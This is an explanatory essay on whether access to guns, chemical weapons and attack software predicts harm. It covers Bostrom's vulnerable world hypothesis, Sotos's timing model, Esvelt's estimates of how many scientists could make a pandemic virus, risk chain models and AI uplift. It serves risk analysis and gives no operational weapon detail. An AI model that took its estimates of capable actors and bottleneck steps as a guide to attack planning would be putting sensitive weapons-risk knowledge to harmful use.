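# Guns, chemical weapons and software: how much does it matter who can get a dangerous technology?

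## What it means for a weapon or a program to be accessible

Governments and companies that debate whether to restrict a dangerous technology often begin by asking how many people could get it. Guns, toxic chemicals and attack software (programs for breaking into computers or disabling them) suggest that this access count is a much less reliable measure of danger than it seems, even though a larger group is more likely to include someone who wants to hurt people. Very large numbers of people can get each of the three, yet the amount of harm people do with them differs by factors of ten, a hundred or more. The kind of harm differs too, since guns and chemicals kill, while attack software mostly costs its victims money and stops things from working.

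Guns, chemical weapons and software are worth comparing because they differ. Guns are easy to get in many places and easy to use. The ingredients of chemical weapons are common, but people rarely turn them into weapons. Anyone can copy a program at almost no cost, so a tool that one person has can spread widely in an afternoon. Criminologists, arms-control specialists and computer security researchers mostly study these technologies separately and use "access" in slightly different senses, so the term needs defining first.

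### Five terms

*Availability* is a property of the tool. A tool is available if it exists in a form that someone other than its maker could obtain. GitHub, a large website where programmers share code, has a policy called *Active Malware or Exploits* that lets members post exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software) for research. An exploit on a public GitHub page is available to the whole internet. If attackers abuse it very widely, GitHub may put it behind a login, temporarily if feasible. The exploit is still available then, but some people who could have downloaded it before no longer can.

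That last change is a change in *access*, which is whether a particular person can in practice obtain the tool, given its price, the law and the equipment it needs. A rifle on a shop shelf is available, but a customer who cannot legally buy it or cannot afford it does not have access to it through that shop. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) also draws this distinction between availability and access for AI systems. If the same customer can buy a rifle from a neighbour who asks no questions, however, they do have access in practice. Access is also wider than ownership, because it includes people who could have the tool by next week but have never wanted it.

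*Ease of use* is how little skill, time and help someone who already has the tool needs to produce its effect. A worker at a chemical plant may handle a toxic substance every day without knowing how to make a weapon from it. The worker has access to the substance, but it is hard to use as a weapon.

*Uptake* is how many of the people with access to a tool use it, for any purpose. Windows computers have long come with "at", a small program that runs a task at a set time. Most owners have never opened it, so its uptake has been low even though access was nearly universal.

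The *misuse rate* is the share of people with access to a tool who use it to do harm in a given period. If 10,000 people in a town have access to a gun and one of them unlawfully shoots somebody this year, the misuse rate is one in 10,000 per year. A misuse rate needs both a stated period and a stated denominator. If only 2,000 of those people ever fire a gun, the same shooting gives a rate of one in 2,000 *users* per year, which is five times as high for the same amount of harm.

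### From access to harm

A count of people with access is only the first number in a longer multiplication. The identity below is this text's own bookkeeping, not a formula from the literature:

> yearly harm = people with access × share able to use the tool × share who try to do harm with it × success rate × damage per success

In symbols, the yearly harm is H = N × a × t × s × d, where N is the number of people with access. Of those people, *a* is the share who could use the tool to cause the harm, and *t* is the share of those able people who try to in a given year. *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, and *d* is the average damage of a success, measured in deaths, dollars or another unit.

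Ease of use affects *a*. Motive affects *t*, as does the choice of one weapon over another, for which terrorism researchers have their own frameworks. Guards, police, software patches and luck all affect *s*. The misuse rate is the product of *a*, *t* and *s*, as long as each offender acts once a year and only completed harm counts. When offenders act more often, such as a criminal who attacks a thousand companies in a year, *t* has to stand for attempts per able person and can be larger than one.

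Uptake sets an upper limit on harmful uses, because it includes them along with all other uses, although it is not a factor in the multiplication. It also gives a rough idea of how many lawful users a restriction would inconvenience.

Some invented numbers show how little the count can settle by itself.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Share able to use it for harm | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
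| Share of able people who try, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Success rate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Damage per success (units) | 10 | 4 |
| Yearly harm (units) | 10 | 100 |

Suppose ten million people have access to tool A. Of these, 100,000 could use it for harm, ten try in a given year, and one succeeds. Another 10,000 people have access to tool B, of whom 5,000 could use it for harm, 50 try, and 25 succeed. Tool A is available to a thousand times as many people but causes a tenth as much total harm, even though a single success with it does more damage.

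The identity is true by definition, and it predicts nothing until somebody fills in the numbers. But it does show that anyone who argues that doubling the number of people with access will double the harm is assuming that the other four quantities stay constant. There is often reason to doubt that assumption, because the people who get a tool late tend to differ from the people who got it early.

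Suppose that tool B spreads from 10,000 people to a million. The newcomers are as able as the first group and succeed as often, but only one in a million of the able newcomers tries to do harm in a year. The number of people with access grows a hundredfold, but yearly harm rises only from 100 units to about 101. If the first holders were careful professionals and the newcomers include many more people with a grudge, harm will instead grow faster than the number of people with access.

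Average damage is easy to underestimate when rare successes cause most of it. Suppose 999 of every thousand successes do one unit of damage each and the remaining one does 10,000. The average is about 11 units, but someone who had watched a few dozen successes would very probably estimate it at one, and would keep that estimate until the most damaging one occurred.

### Three ways of being dual-use

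All three technologies are dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful uses, but the label covers rather different situations.

A gun is a finished weapon with lawful uses. Hunters, sport shooters, police officers and people who want to defend their homes use the same object that a murderer uses. In 2020 the US State Department took many firearms off its Munitions List, the list of goods whose export it controls as military, and passed them to the Commerce Department. Exporters still needed authorisation for them. *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2020) describes many of these items as widely available in shops in the United States and abroad, and gives a .22 calibre rifle as an example. The State Department kept control of firearms that a U.S. government notice about the change called "inherently military", and of those that gave the country a critical military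 or intelligence advantage.

Here, a gun's wide retail sale was taken as a sign that it gave no army a special advantage. That may well be right, but how much harm buyers do with such guns in their own country is a separate question.

A chemical weapon starts with a material that somebody makes, ships and stores for ordinary reasons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, therefore defines them by purpose. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty does not prohibit. Those purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The types and quantities must also fit the purpose. Inspectors cannot see intent, so this second condition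 helps by giving them something they can check, such as whether a stockpile is far larger than the business needs.

Lawyers call this approach the general purpose criterion. Unlike a list of forbidden substances, it also covers toxic chemicals that chemists have yet to develop, as The Trench's *What is a CW* explains. The treaty's lists, called schedules, set out what states must declare and open to inspection, but a substance that is on none of them can still be a weapon. According to OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, chlorine is on no schedule and industry uses it all over the world, but attackers have used it as a weapon. Police may lawfully use tear gas against rioters in their own country, but under the treaty the same gas becomes a chemical weapon when an army uses it as a method of warfare, as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* makes clear.

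Software is dual-use in a closer sense, because defenders and attackers often do the same thing with it. Companies hire people to try to break into their networks, to find out whether attackers could. *Tool*, an entry in the catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE, distinguishes *malware*, which was made for malicious use, from *tools*, which were not. One of its examples of a tool is Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for people who stage mock attacks on their clients. Real attackers buy it, steal licences for it, or crack the trial version. MITRE also lists the scheduling program "at" in the same catalogue of software as the ransomware that criminals use to lock up a victim's files for money.

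Permission often settles whether a use is harmful when the maker's intention does not. The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime treats a security test as lawful if the system's owner or operator has authorised it, even if the test seriously disrupts the system. Without authorisation, the same test can be a crime. The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, whose text the Council of the European Union circulated in 2025, applies the same idea to programs. Article 11 requires states to make it an offence to produce, sell, obtain or possess a program designed primarily for computer crime, but only if the person intends it to be used for such a crime. The offence does not cover authorised testing or protection.

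These differences affect who gets counted as having access. For guns, it is natural to count the people who can get a finished weapon. For software, it is natural to count the people who can get a copy, whether or not they could do anything with it. For chemicals, one could count the people who can get the material or the people who can get a finished weapon, and the two counts can be very different. Suppose that ten million people can get some toxic material and one in 100,000 of them could make a weapon of it. An analyst who treats the material as the tool will report ten million people with access and a tiny share able to use it, while one who treats the finished weapon as the tool will report a hundred people with access, all of them able. Both will get the same yearly harm from the identity, because they only account for skill in different factors. But the first count is 100,000 times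 larger and would make a much more alarming headline, so it makes little sense to compare the number of gun owners with the number of people who have access to toxic chemicals to judge which is the bigger danger.

### Why the comparison comes up for AI

An AI model is software that people can copy or use over the internet. When an attacker uses one to break into a computer, it raises the same problem as other attack software. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the problem similarly: helpful and harmful requests are hard to tell apart, so a developer who blocks too many of them hinders defenders.

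The same assessment also warns that general-purpose models can reduce the expertise a malicious person would need to obtain a biological or chemical weapon. Some experts reply that a novice would still have to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. In the terms above, getting the equipment and materials is a matter of access, and carrying out the procedures is a matter of ease of use. A chatbot that explains things well mainly increases ease of use. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) places the distinctive danger in automated systems that would combine knowledge with planning, purchasing and physical laboratory work. Such a system could increase both access and ease of use.

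It is also unclear whom a model would help most. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Trained scientists may already be able to make such weapons, so a model would mainly raise their success rate or save them time. For beginners, the question is whether a model would make them able to do so at all.

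That makes AI hard to assess by counting who has access, because a model has its own users and may also change what people can do with things they could already get. Suppose a good enough AI adviser raises the share of tool A's ten million holders who can use it for harm from one in 100 to one in two. Yearly harm would rise from 10 units to 500, even though nobody had gained access to tool A. This assumes that the newly able people would try as often and succeed as often as those who were already able, which is far from certain.

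## The view that risk grows with the number of people who have access

A person can think well of people in general and still worry about how many of them can get a dangerous tool. Suppose that one person in a million would use some weapon to kill as many strangers as possible. A random group of 10,000 people has about a 1% chance of including such a person. A group of a million has a 63% chance, and a group of ten million will almost certainly include several. The good behaviour of everyone else in the group does not make up for a massacre.

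The argument is strongest when a single use would be a catastrophe. A country can function with some murderers among its ten million gun owners, but it might not survive a few people who can each start a plague. The main texts for this view are therefore about nuclear and biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied the argument to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He would bet against biological attacks starting as soon as AI makes them widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack when the risk is "added up across millions of people and a few years of time".

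### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He discusses the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard thought of in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

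In this imaginary history, Szilard sees the danger at once but cannot contain it. He has to tell other physicists about the discovery to persuade them to keep it secret. The government can close the physics departments, but the physicists who lose their jobs will try to work out why, and scientists abroad will make the same discovery. After a few cities have been destroyed, the government can confiscate glass and batteries, but people will hide some, and broken panes will be easy to find for years. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people leave the cities and live without electricity under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

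The people who set off the bombs belong to what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual": those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Some would do it out of hatred or revenge, some as part of an extortion plot, some because of delusions, and some to see what would happen. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which in a world of eight billion means more than 8,000 people. None of them would have to destroy civilisation alone. Even someone who could make a bomb in an afternoon would find it very hard to carry hundreds of them to hundreds of cities, but hundreds of people could each destroy one city.

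The number of people who can safely have access to a technology depends on how much harm one use can do. Bostrom imagines a bomb with a yield of only a few kilotons that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Most cities would probably survive if such a bomb were possible. If a similar team could make a biological agent that kills billions in the same time, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

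Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. He treats it as roughly equally likely that an easy new weapon would let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, as devastation. That would take about 1,200 attackers if each could kill a million people, and twelve if each could kill a hundred million. Cutting the residual from 8,000 people to 4,000 would therefore not prevent devastation in any of the five cases.

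It would help only if the technology needed between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from one up to 8,000, the chance that it falls in that range is about 8%, in line with Bostrom's figure.

The same arithmetic applies to restrictions on access. A rule that keeps the weapon from a random half of the population also keeps it from about half of the residual, which achieves little if a handful of attackers is enough. Restrictions work much better at the start, when perhaps only the staff of one type of laboratory can use the new technology. A group that small may contain nobody from the residual, and Bostrom thinks that screening job applicants more closely could meaningfully reduce the risk for a few years. Once the ingredients are everywhere, he considers controls on them useless and turns to surveillance. In one of his scenarios,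 everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether such a technology remains to be discovered, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does.

### How long until somebody uses it?

Bostrom's argument has no timetable, but the physician John Sotos worked one out. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2019) models how long a civilisation lasts once some of its members can make a biological weapon that would end it.

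The model has two inputs. E is the number of people who can make and deliver the weapon, here called holders, and P is the probability that any one holder uses it in a given year. In the earlier multiplication, E is the number of people with access times the share able to use the tool, and P combines the share who try with their success rate.

One holder gets through a year without using the weapon with probability 1 − P. If the holders act independently of each other, the probability that all E of them do so is (1 − P) multiplied by itself E times. Over y years, the chance of no use at all is

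> (1 − P)^(E×y)

The median time to first use is the value of y that makes this equal to one half. Taking logarithms gives E × y × ln(1 − P) = −0.69. When P is tiny, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so

> median time to first use ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and counted 179,765 people who had written five or more papers on genetic techniques. If P, each person's chance of using the weapon in a year, is one in a million, the median time to first use is about 4 years. It is about 39 years if P is one in ten million, and about 3,900 years if P is one in a billion. Overall, Sotos predicts a median survival time for humanity of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology and society.

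In this model, a civilisation that survives the first median period is no safer afterwards, because its chance of surviving the next one is again one half. After 80 such periods, only one civilisation in 2^80, or roughly one in 10^24, is left. Sotos offers this as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe with so many planets. The mathematician Joshua Cooper had made a similar proposal earlier, in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He argued that any species with computers good enough for space travel will almost immediately use them to work out its own genetics, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone.

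The lack of any sign of other civilisations adds little support to either model, because there may have been none to destroy themselves. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) found that properly allowing for scientific uncertainty about how often life and intelligence arise leaves a substantial chance that humans are alone in the observable universe.

Halving the number of holders doubles the median wait in Sotos's formula. This sounds far better than Bostrom's 5% or 10% because the formula is about when devastation happens, not whether it happens at all, as Bostrom's figure is. Doubling the wait from 4 years to 8 does little for anyone who hopes that civilisation will last for centuries, unless somebody builds a defence in the extra time.

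### What the counts count

Sotos counted authors, while Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has warned for years about engineered pandemics, started from the number of doctorates. The two methods give very different totals, and Esvelt's own estimates also differ widely from one another.

In testimony to a subcommittee of the US Congress in December 2021, Esvelt estimated how many people could make a virus by following published instructions (*Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*). He started with the more than two million people who had received a doctorate in the life sciences or bioengineering over the previous 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had training in a relevant laboratory technique and that one in twenty of those was practised enough to make a virus, which gives about 5,000 people.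 He added that there might be as many technicians and students with the same ability, and put the total in the "thousands". Both shares are assumptions, and changing each to one in ten would raise the 5,000 to 20,000.

A year later, Esvelt (2022) used a different method in *Delay, Detect, Defend* and estimated "perhaps 30,000" people. The United States had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology in 20 years. Esvelt estimated that at least three times as many scientists in neighbouring fields could follow the simplest procedures, which brings the total to 10,000, and that the United States trains about a third of such scientists worldwide. The paper's list of key points gives a more cautious lower bound of over 1,000 people. An interview, *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, gives the estimate as "at least 30,000" people who could make an influenza virus.

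All of these numbers depend on someone identifying a virus that would cause a new pandemic if released. Esvelt told Congress that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had identified one at the time, so nobody had access to a credible pandemic weapon. He feared that researchers would identify such a virus and publish it, and that the number of people with access would jump from zero to thousands overnight.

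Putting each count into Sotos's formula gives the waits below. Esvelt did not use the formula.

| Count | Who is in it | Median wait if P is one in a million | Median wait if P is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 (Esvelt) | People who could make a pandemic virus once somebody had identified it | 690 years | 690,000 years |
| Over 5,000 (Esvelt) | People with doctorates and well-practised laboratory skills | 140 years | 140,000 years |
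| Perhaps 30,000 (Esvelt) | People with doctorates who could follow the simplest procedures | 23 years | 23,000 years |
| 179,765 (Sotos) | Authors of five or more papers on genetic techniques | 4 years | 3,900 years |

The figure of 30,000 soon appeared in writing about AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives it as the number of people with the talent, training and access to technology to "create new pathogens". Esvelt's narrower claim was about making viruses that scientists had already described. The paper then states the access view plainly: the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills millions is "proportional to the number of people with the skills and access" to make one. It concludes that if AI assistants gave orders of magnitude more people the skills, the risk would also grow by orders of magnitude.

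Risk cannot stay strictly proportional to the number of holders as that number grows, because a probability cannot exceed one. If 30,000 holders produce a 1% chance of an attack per year, then on Sotos's assumptions three million produce a 63% chance rather than 100%. For small risks, proportionality is still a good approximation as long as the new holders are like the old ones.

### Where the arithmetic is weak

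The biggest problem with the formula is that P is so uncertain. The counts in the table differ by a factor of about 180, but the two values of P differ by a factor of a thousand, and nobody has shown that the true value lies between them. People can therefore get an alarming or a reassuring answer by choosing P to suit.

Esvelt has come closest to an estimate. In the interview he put the chance that somebody would make and release a newly identified pandemic virus at between 0.5% and 3% per year. Divided among 30,000 holders, that gives a P of between one in six million and one in a million. The median wait for a release would be between about 23 and 140 years for each such virus. He used a chance of 1% to argue against looking for these viruses. He thinks at most one in a hundred of those in nature causes a pandemic in any given century, so identifying one would prevent at most a hundredth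 of a pandemic per century on average, while a 1% yearly chance of release would cause about one.

But Esvelt also said that the chance is hard to judge, because he knows of only one person in history who would definitely have done it. That person was Seiichi Endo, a trained virologist in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. One case shows that P is not zero, but it is too little evidence to distinguish one in a million from one in ten million, and that difference moves the median from decades to centuries.

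The formula also gives every holder the same P, which cannot be right. Suppose instead that each of Sotos's 179,765 authors has a one-in-a-million chance of being a person who would use the weapon within the year, and that the others never would. The risk in the first year is still about 16%. In Sotos's version that risk recurs every year, so the chance that somebody has used the weapon reaches about 97% after 20 years. In the other version, if nobody uses the weapon in the first year, the group contained no such person, and it stays safe until someone new joins. If a thirtieth of the authors retire each year and newcomers replace them, the median wait until someone uses the weapon is about 86 years, compared with 4 in Sotos's version.

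Real people are somewhere in between, since someone who would never have hurt anybody at 30 may be full of hatred at 50. But the example shows that "one in a million" can mean very different things, because Bostrom's figure is a share of people and Sotos's is a yearly chance for each person.

The risk also depends on who gains access. Amodei suspects that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, because someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Amodei mentions exceptions, including Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. *Dark Speculation* (2025), on quantifying the risks of advanced AI, says there is little to no overlap between the people who know how to make a biological weapon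 and the people who wish to use one. If AI gives the second group the skills of the first, the average P of the holders rises along with their number, and the risk grows faster than the number of holders. Trials of AI uplift can test whether current models do provide those skills.

Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection to his own worry, which is that the disturbed, unskilled people whom AI would help most may not want a biological weapon. It could infect them too, it does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and a project lasting months takes more patience than most of them have. In that case, the chance that any one newcomer would attack would be very low, and risk would grow more slowly than the number of people with access. Amodei calls this flimsy protection, because motives change and because ideologically motivated terrorists have shown plenty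 of patience.

Holders also don't act independently. If a cult recruits 50 virologists, its leader makes one decision for all of them, so there are fewer separate chances of a first attack than the count suggests. The formula therefore probably predicts the first attack too early, and it doesn't cover how quickly other people might copy that attack. Bostrom expects copying, and it is one of his reasons for thinking that easily made nuclear weapons would destroy many cities rather than one.

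The remaining term, E, stands for people who can make the weapon and deliver it, and a count of authors does not measure that. Someone can appear on five genetics papers as a statistician or head of department and be very bad at laboratory work. The count also misses skilled technicians who never publish. Esvelt's numbers are closer because he tried to allow for skill, but even the people he counts have only made a virus. They would still have to keep the work secret and carry out the attack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats the distinction between having information and having practical skill as one that has framed the field from the beginning. The risk chain model, which breaks an attack into steps that can each fail, starts from the same distinction.

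### Are small groups becoming more dangerous?

People who hold the access view usually also believe that technology keeps letting fewer people do more damage. The economist Robin Hanson doubts this. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018) wrote that many people in the technology world believed it of guns, bombs, germs, hacking and much else, but that he had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also worried about basing policy on extreme scenarios, since people can invent them as easily to oppose stronger government as to support it.

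Hanson later added two remarks by others. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who worked on catastrophic risks at Bostrom's institute, had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons through history, which rose extremely steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, the heavier weapons needed large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. His remark is more useful than Kelly's because it suggests a reason. The most destructive weapons have also needed the most money and organisation, so the growth in their power mostly went to states.

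People who hold the access view can accept all of this and reply that the past is a poor guide to a tool that nobody has had before. The physicist Michael Nielsen makes this case in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off, but everything he knew was about a different kind of explosive. Nielsen also answers the argument that if an easy way to cause a catastrophe existed, somebody or something would have stumbled on it by now. He replies that chance has produced only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous ones.

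Esvelt gives a simpler reason why nobody has released a pandemic virus, which is that there was no known virus to release. Even if there had been one, a short period without an attack would prove little. If 30,000 people had been able to use such a weapon for ten years and none had done so, that would be 300,000 holder-years without an attack. By the usual statistical rule, this would rule out values of P above about one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. P could still be ten times as high as the one in a million that gives Sotos his 4 years.

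This reply works only for new tools, though. People have had guns for centuries and large chemical industries for well over a hundred years. Millions of people have held these tools over that time, which adds up to an enormous number of holder-years, so the rarity of mass killings with them is good evidence of how low P has been.

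## The view that skill, materials and motive limit harm more than access does

Mass killings may be rare because getting a weapon, or a description of one, is only a small part of carrying out an attack. The attacker also has to choose a plan, find the materials, make the weapon work, avoid arrest and use the weapon. Most people with access to a dangerous tool have no wish to do any of this, and many of those who do will fail, so the number of people with access can be enormous and still be a poor guide to harm.

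Most of the detailed work behind this view is about biological weapons, where reading about a weapon still leaves someone very far from having one. The reasoning also applies to other weapons, and Campbell, Herington and White (2023) extended it to chemistry in *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk*.

### An attack as a chain of steps

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson ask whether the greater biological danger comes from the many actors with few resources or the few with a lot. Their risk chain model starts with actors who intend to do harm and must complete a series of steps to succeed. Failing at any step ends the attempt.

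An actor's chance of passing a step depends on its "power", which Campbell and colleagues describe as expertise or access to resources. Their scale runs from laypeople who can buy only what ordinary shops sell, through committed and fairly knowledgeable people with some laboratory equipment, up to states, which can hire experts and keep a project going for years.

Sandberg and Nelson assume that an actor's chance of passing a step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve. Very weak actors almost always fail, very strong ones almost always pass, and in between a modest gain in power makes a large difference. They also assume that power follows a power law, so the number of actors falls steeply as power rises. In one such distribution, whatever level of power one starts from, there are a hundredth as many actors at ten times that level.

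Together, these assumptions give the expected number of successes at each level of power x:

> successes = m(x) × p(x)^k

Here m(x) is the number of actors with power x, p(x) is their chance of passing one step, and k is the number of steps. As power rises, m falls and p rises. The exponent k applies only to p, so the more steps there are, the more ability matters relative to the number of actors.

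Sandberg and Nelson found that the most likely culprit in a biological attack would be a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps required for an attack falls, weak actors quickly become more likely culprits than powerful ones.

Suppose a million weak actors each have a 0.1 chance of passing any given step, and a hundred strong actors each have a 0.9 chance.

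| Steps in the chain | Successes by a million weak actors | Successes by a hundred strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 81 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 6 | 1 | 53 |

Each extra step eliminates nine in ten of the remaining weak actors but only one in ten of the strong. The weak outnumber the strong 10,000 to one at the start, so they account for nearly all the successes when there are two steps. With six steps, the strong account for 53 of every 54 successes.

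With six steps, doubling the number of weak actors would add only one success, while doubling their chance of passing each step from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise their successes from 1 to 64. Counting the people who have access would reveal only the first change.

The example also suggests why guns are so different from chemical weapons. Someone who has a gun and wants to shoot a neighbour has very few steps left, so the number of people with guns matters a great deal. There are many more steps for someone who starts with an industrial chemical. Software can resemble either case, because writing an attack program may take many difficult steps, while running a copy takes few.

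The model compares culprits but does not give the probability of an attack. It makes the wildly pessimistic assumption that all million weak actors intend to attack. The result would also change if strong actors were less willing than weak ones. If only one in a hundred strong actors made an attempt, their expected number of successes at six steps would be about 0.5, and weak actors would again be expected to have more. Nelson still thinks that strong actors get too little attention. In an article quoted in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complain that AI companies concentrate on lone terrorists using viruses and neglect states and terrorist groups.

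### Small gains, second tries and very hard steps

Because the chances multiply, small improvements at every step can produce a large one overall. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, illustrated this with data from an OpenAI exercise. A hundred people wrote answers to five tasks that roughly matched the stages of a biological attack. Half could use a chatbot as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Experts scored the answers for accuracy out of ten.

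Walsh treated these marks as chances of success, drew one at random for each stage, multiplied the five together, and repeated this 10,000 times. Walsh assumed that every successful attack would kill 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths was 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, or 3.4 times as many. An improvement of about 28% at each of the five stages would be enough to produce this increase.

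These figures are only an illustration. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the groups, and it is very generous to treat a good mark for a written plan as the chance of carrying it out. Walsh also warns that chain models can oversimplify, because a real plot may not include every step.

Another simplification is that actors in the chain get one try at each step. Suppose that the weak actors in the invented example can try each step ten times, that failures have no consequences, and that the tries are independent. Their chance of passing a step rises from 10% to 65%, and a million of them now achieve about 76,000 successes in a six-step chain, up from one. In reality, failures use up money and may attract the police, and someone who lacks a skill will often fail the same way ten times. But patience clearly matters, so an amateur who keeps trying may be more dangerous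 than an expert who makes little effort.

The steps also differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson found that when they do, the hardest step is the main limit on what an actor can achieve. Suppose a million people attempt a task with six steps. Each person has a 90% chance of passing each of the first five steps, but only a one in 100,000 chance of passing the sixth. About six people would complete the task. Making the five easy steps certain would raise that to ten, whereas making people ten times as likely to pass the hard step would raise it to about 59.

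In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, argues that the hardest step in developing a new biological weapon comes late, in the realistic testing that a designer would have to repeat after every change. He estimates that this step is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier ones, and concludes that only a deliberate and well-funded effort could get past it. If he is right, restricting access to laboratory tools would achieve little, because it would stop people who were going to fail anyway, while any organisation able to afford the testing could get round the restriction. Montague would rather have intelligence agencies look for the large programmes that such work requires.

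Montague presents this as an answer to Sandberg and Nelson. He reads them as saying that weak actors pose most of the danger, but their model implies that only for short chains, so his view is closer to theirs than he suggests. He bases his estimate of the difficulty on theoretical judgement because there is so little data.

A hard step protects people only if every attacker has to complete it. Esvelt feared that well-meaning scientists would do the hardest part for everyone by identifying a pandemic virus and publishing it. Montague answers that a known disease is much less dangerous than a new one, because doctors have vaccines, tests and experience. That is a good argument about smallpox, but it is weaker for a newly identified virus, since doctors would have had no time to prepare.

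### What written instructions leave out

Even a step that somebody has already completed can be hard to repeat, because it may depend on *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not convey. A baker may know by touch when dough is ready, but a beginner who reads the baker's description will still ruin a few loaves.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, has made the fullest case that tacit knowledge limits biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she examined past programmes and found that acquiring the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. Success also depended on how managers organised the work and whether staff could learn from each other. Her later book of the same name compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with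 Aum Shinrikyo's.

The book distinguishes two kinds of tacit knowledge, following the sociologist Harry Collins. People could put the first kind into words but need direct contact to notice it and pass it on, as when a laboratory visitor sees a technician do something the written procedure omits. The second kind is too complex or too unconscious for anyone to explain, and a newcomer learns it only by working with experts for a long time. Scientists also adapt standard procedures to their own laboratories and rarely record the changes, so even an honest and detailed document is incomplete.

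One controversial influenza paper, eight pages long, rested on ten years of preparation and four of research by a large team, according to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of the book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). The reviews also describe long delays and repeated failures when the United States and the Soviet Union moved weapons work from one site or team to another. Both governments were trying to repeat their own work, and had far more help than a stranger with a published paper would have.

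Secrecy makes these difficulties worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a covert programme restricts the flow of knowledge even more than an open one does. If a terrorist group keeps its members apart to avoid arrest, they can't correct each other's mistakes.

Such weapons are still possible despite these obstacles. The Soviet programme was inefficient but produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, according to an account that Eden and colleagues cite. A lack of tacit knowledge delays a rich and patient state but may stop a small group altogether.

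Tacit knowledge is also hard to quantify. Kathleen Vogel, who has studied the same Soviet history, criticises analysts for a "technological frame" that gives too much weight to materials and equipment and too little to the people who use them. But in *Bioweapons proliferation*, which discusses the scientists at a former Soviet weapons facility in Kazakhstan, she finds that existing ideas about tacit knowledge are also insufficient for assessing the threat. An analyst can be sure that skill matters without knowing whether a particular group would need six months or ten years to acquire it.

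The need for tacit knowledge offers much less protection when people can get the finished product. A buyer can fire a rifle with almost none of the skill needed to design and make it, and a working program is similar. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that laboratory equipment is not a black box that anyone can operate, but a gun comes fairly close to being one.

### Why attackers prefer simple tools

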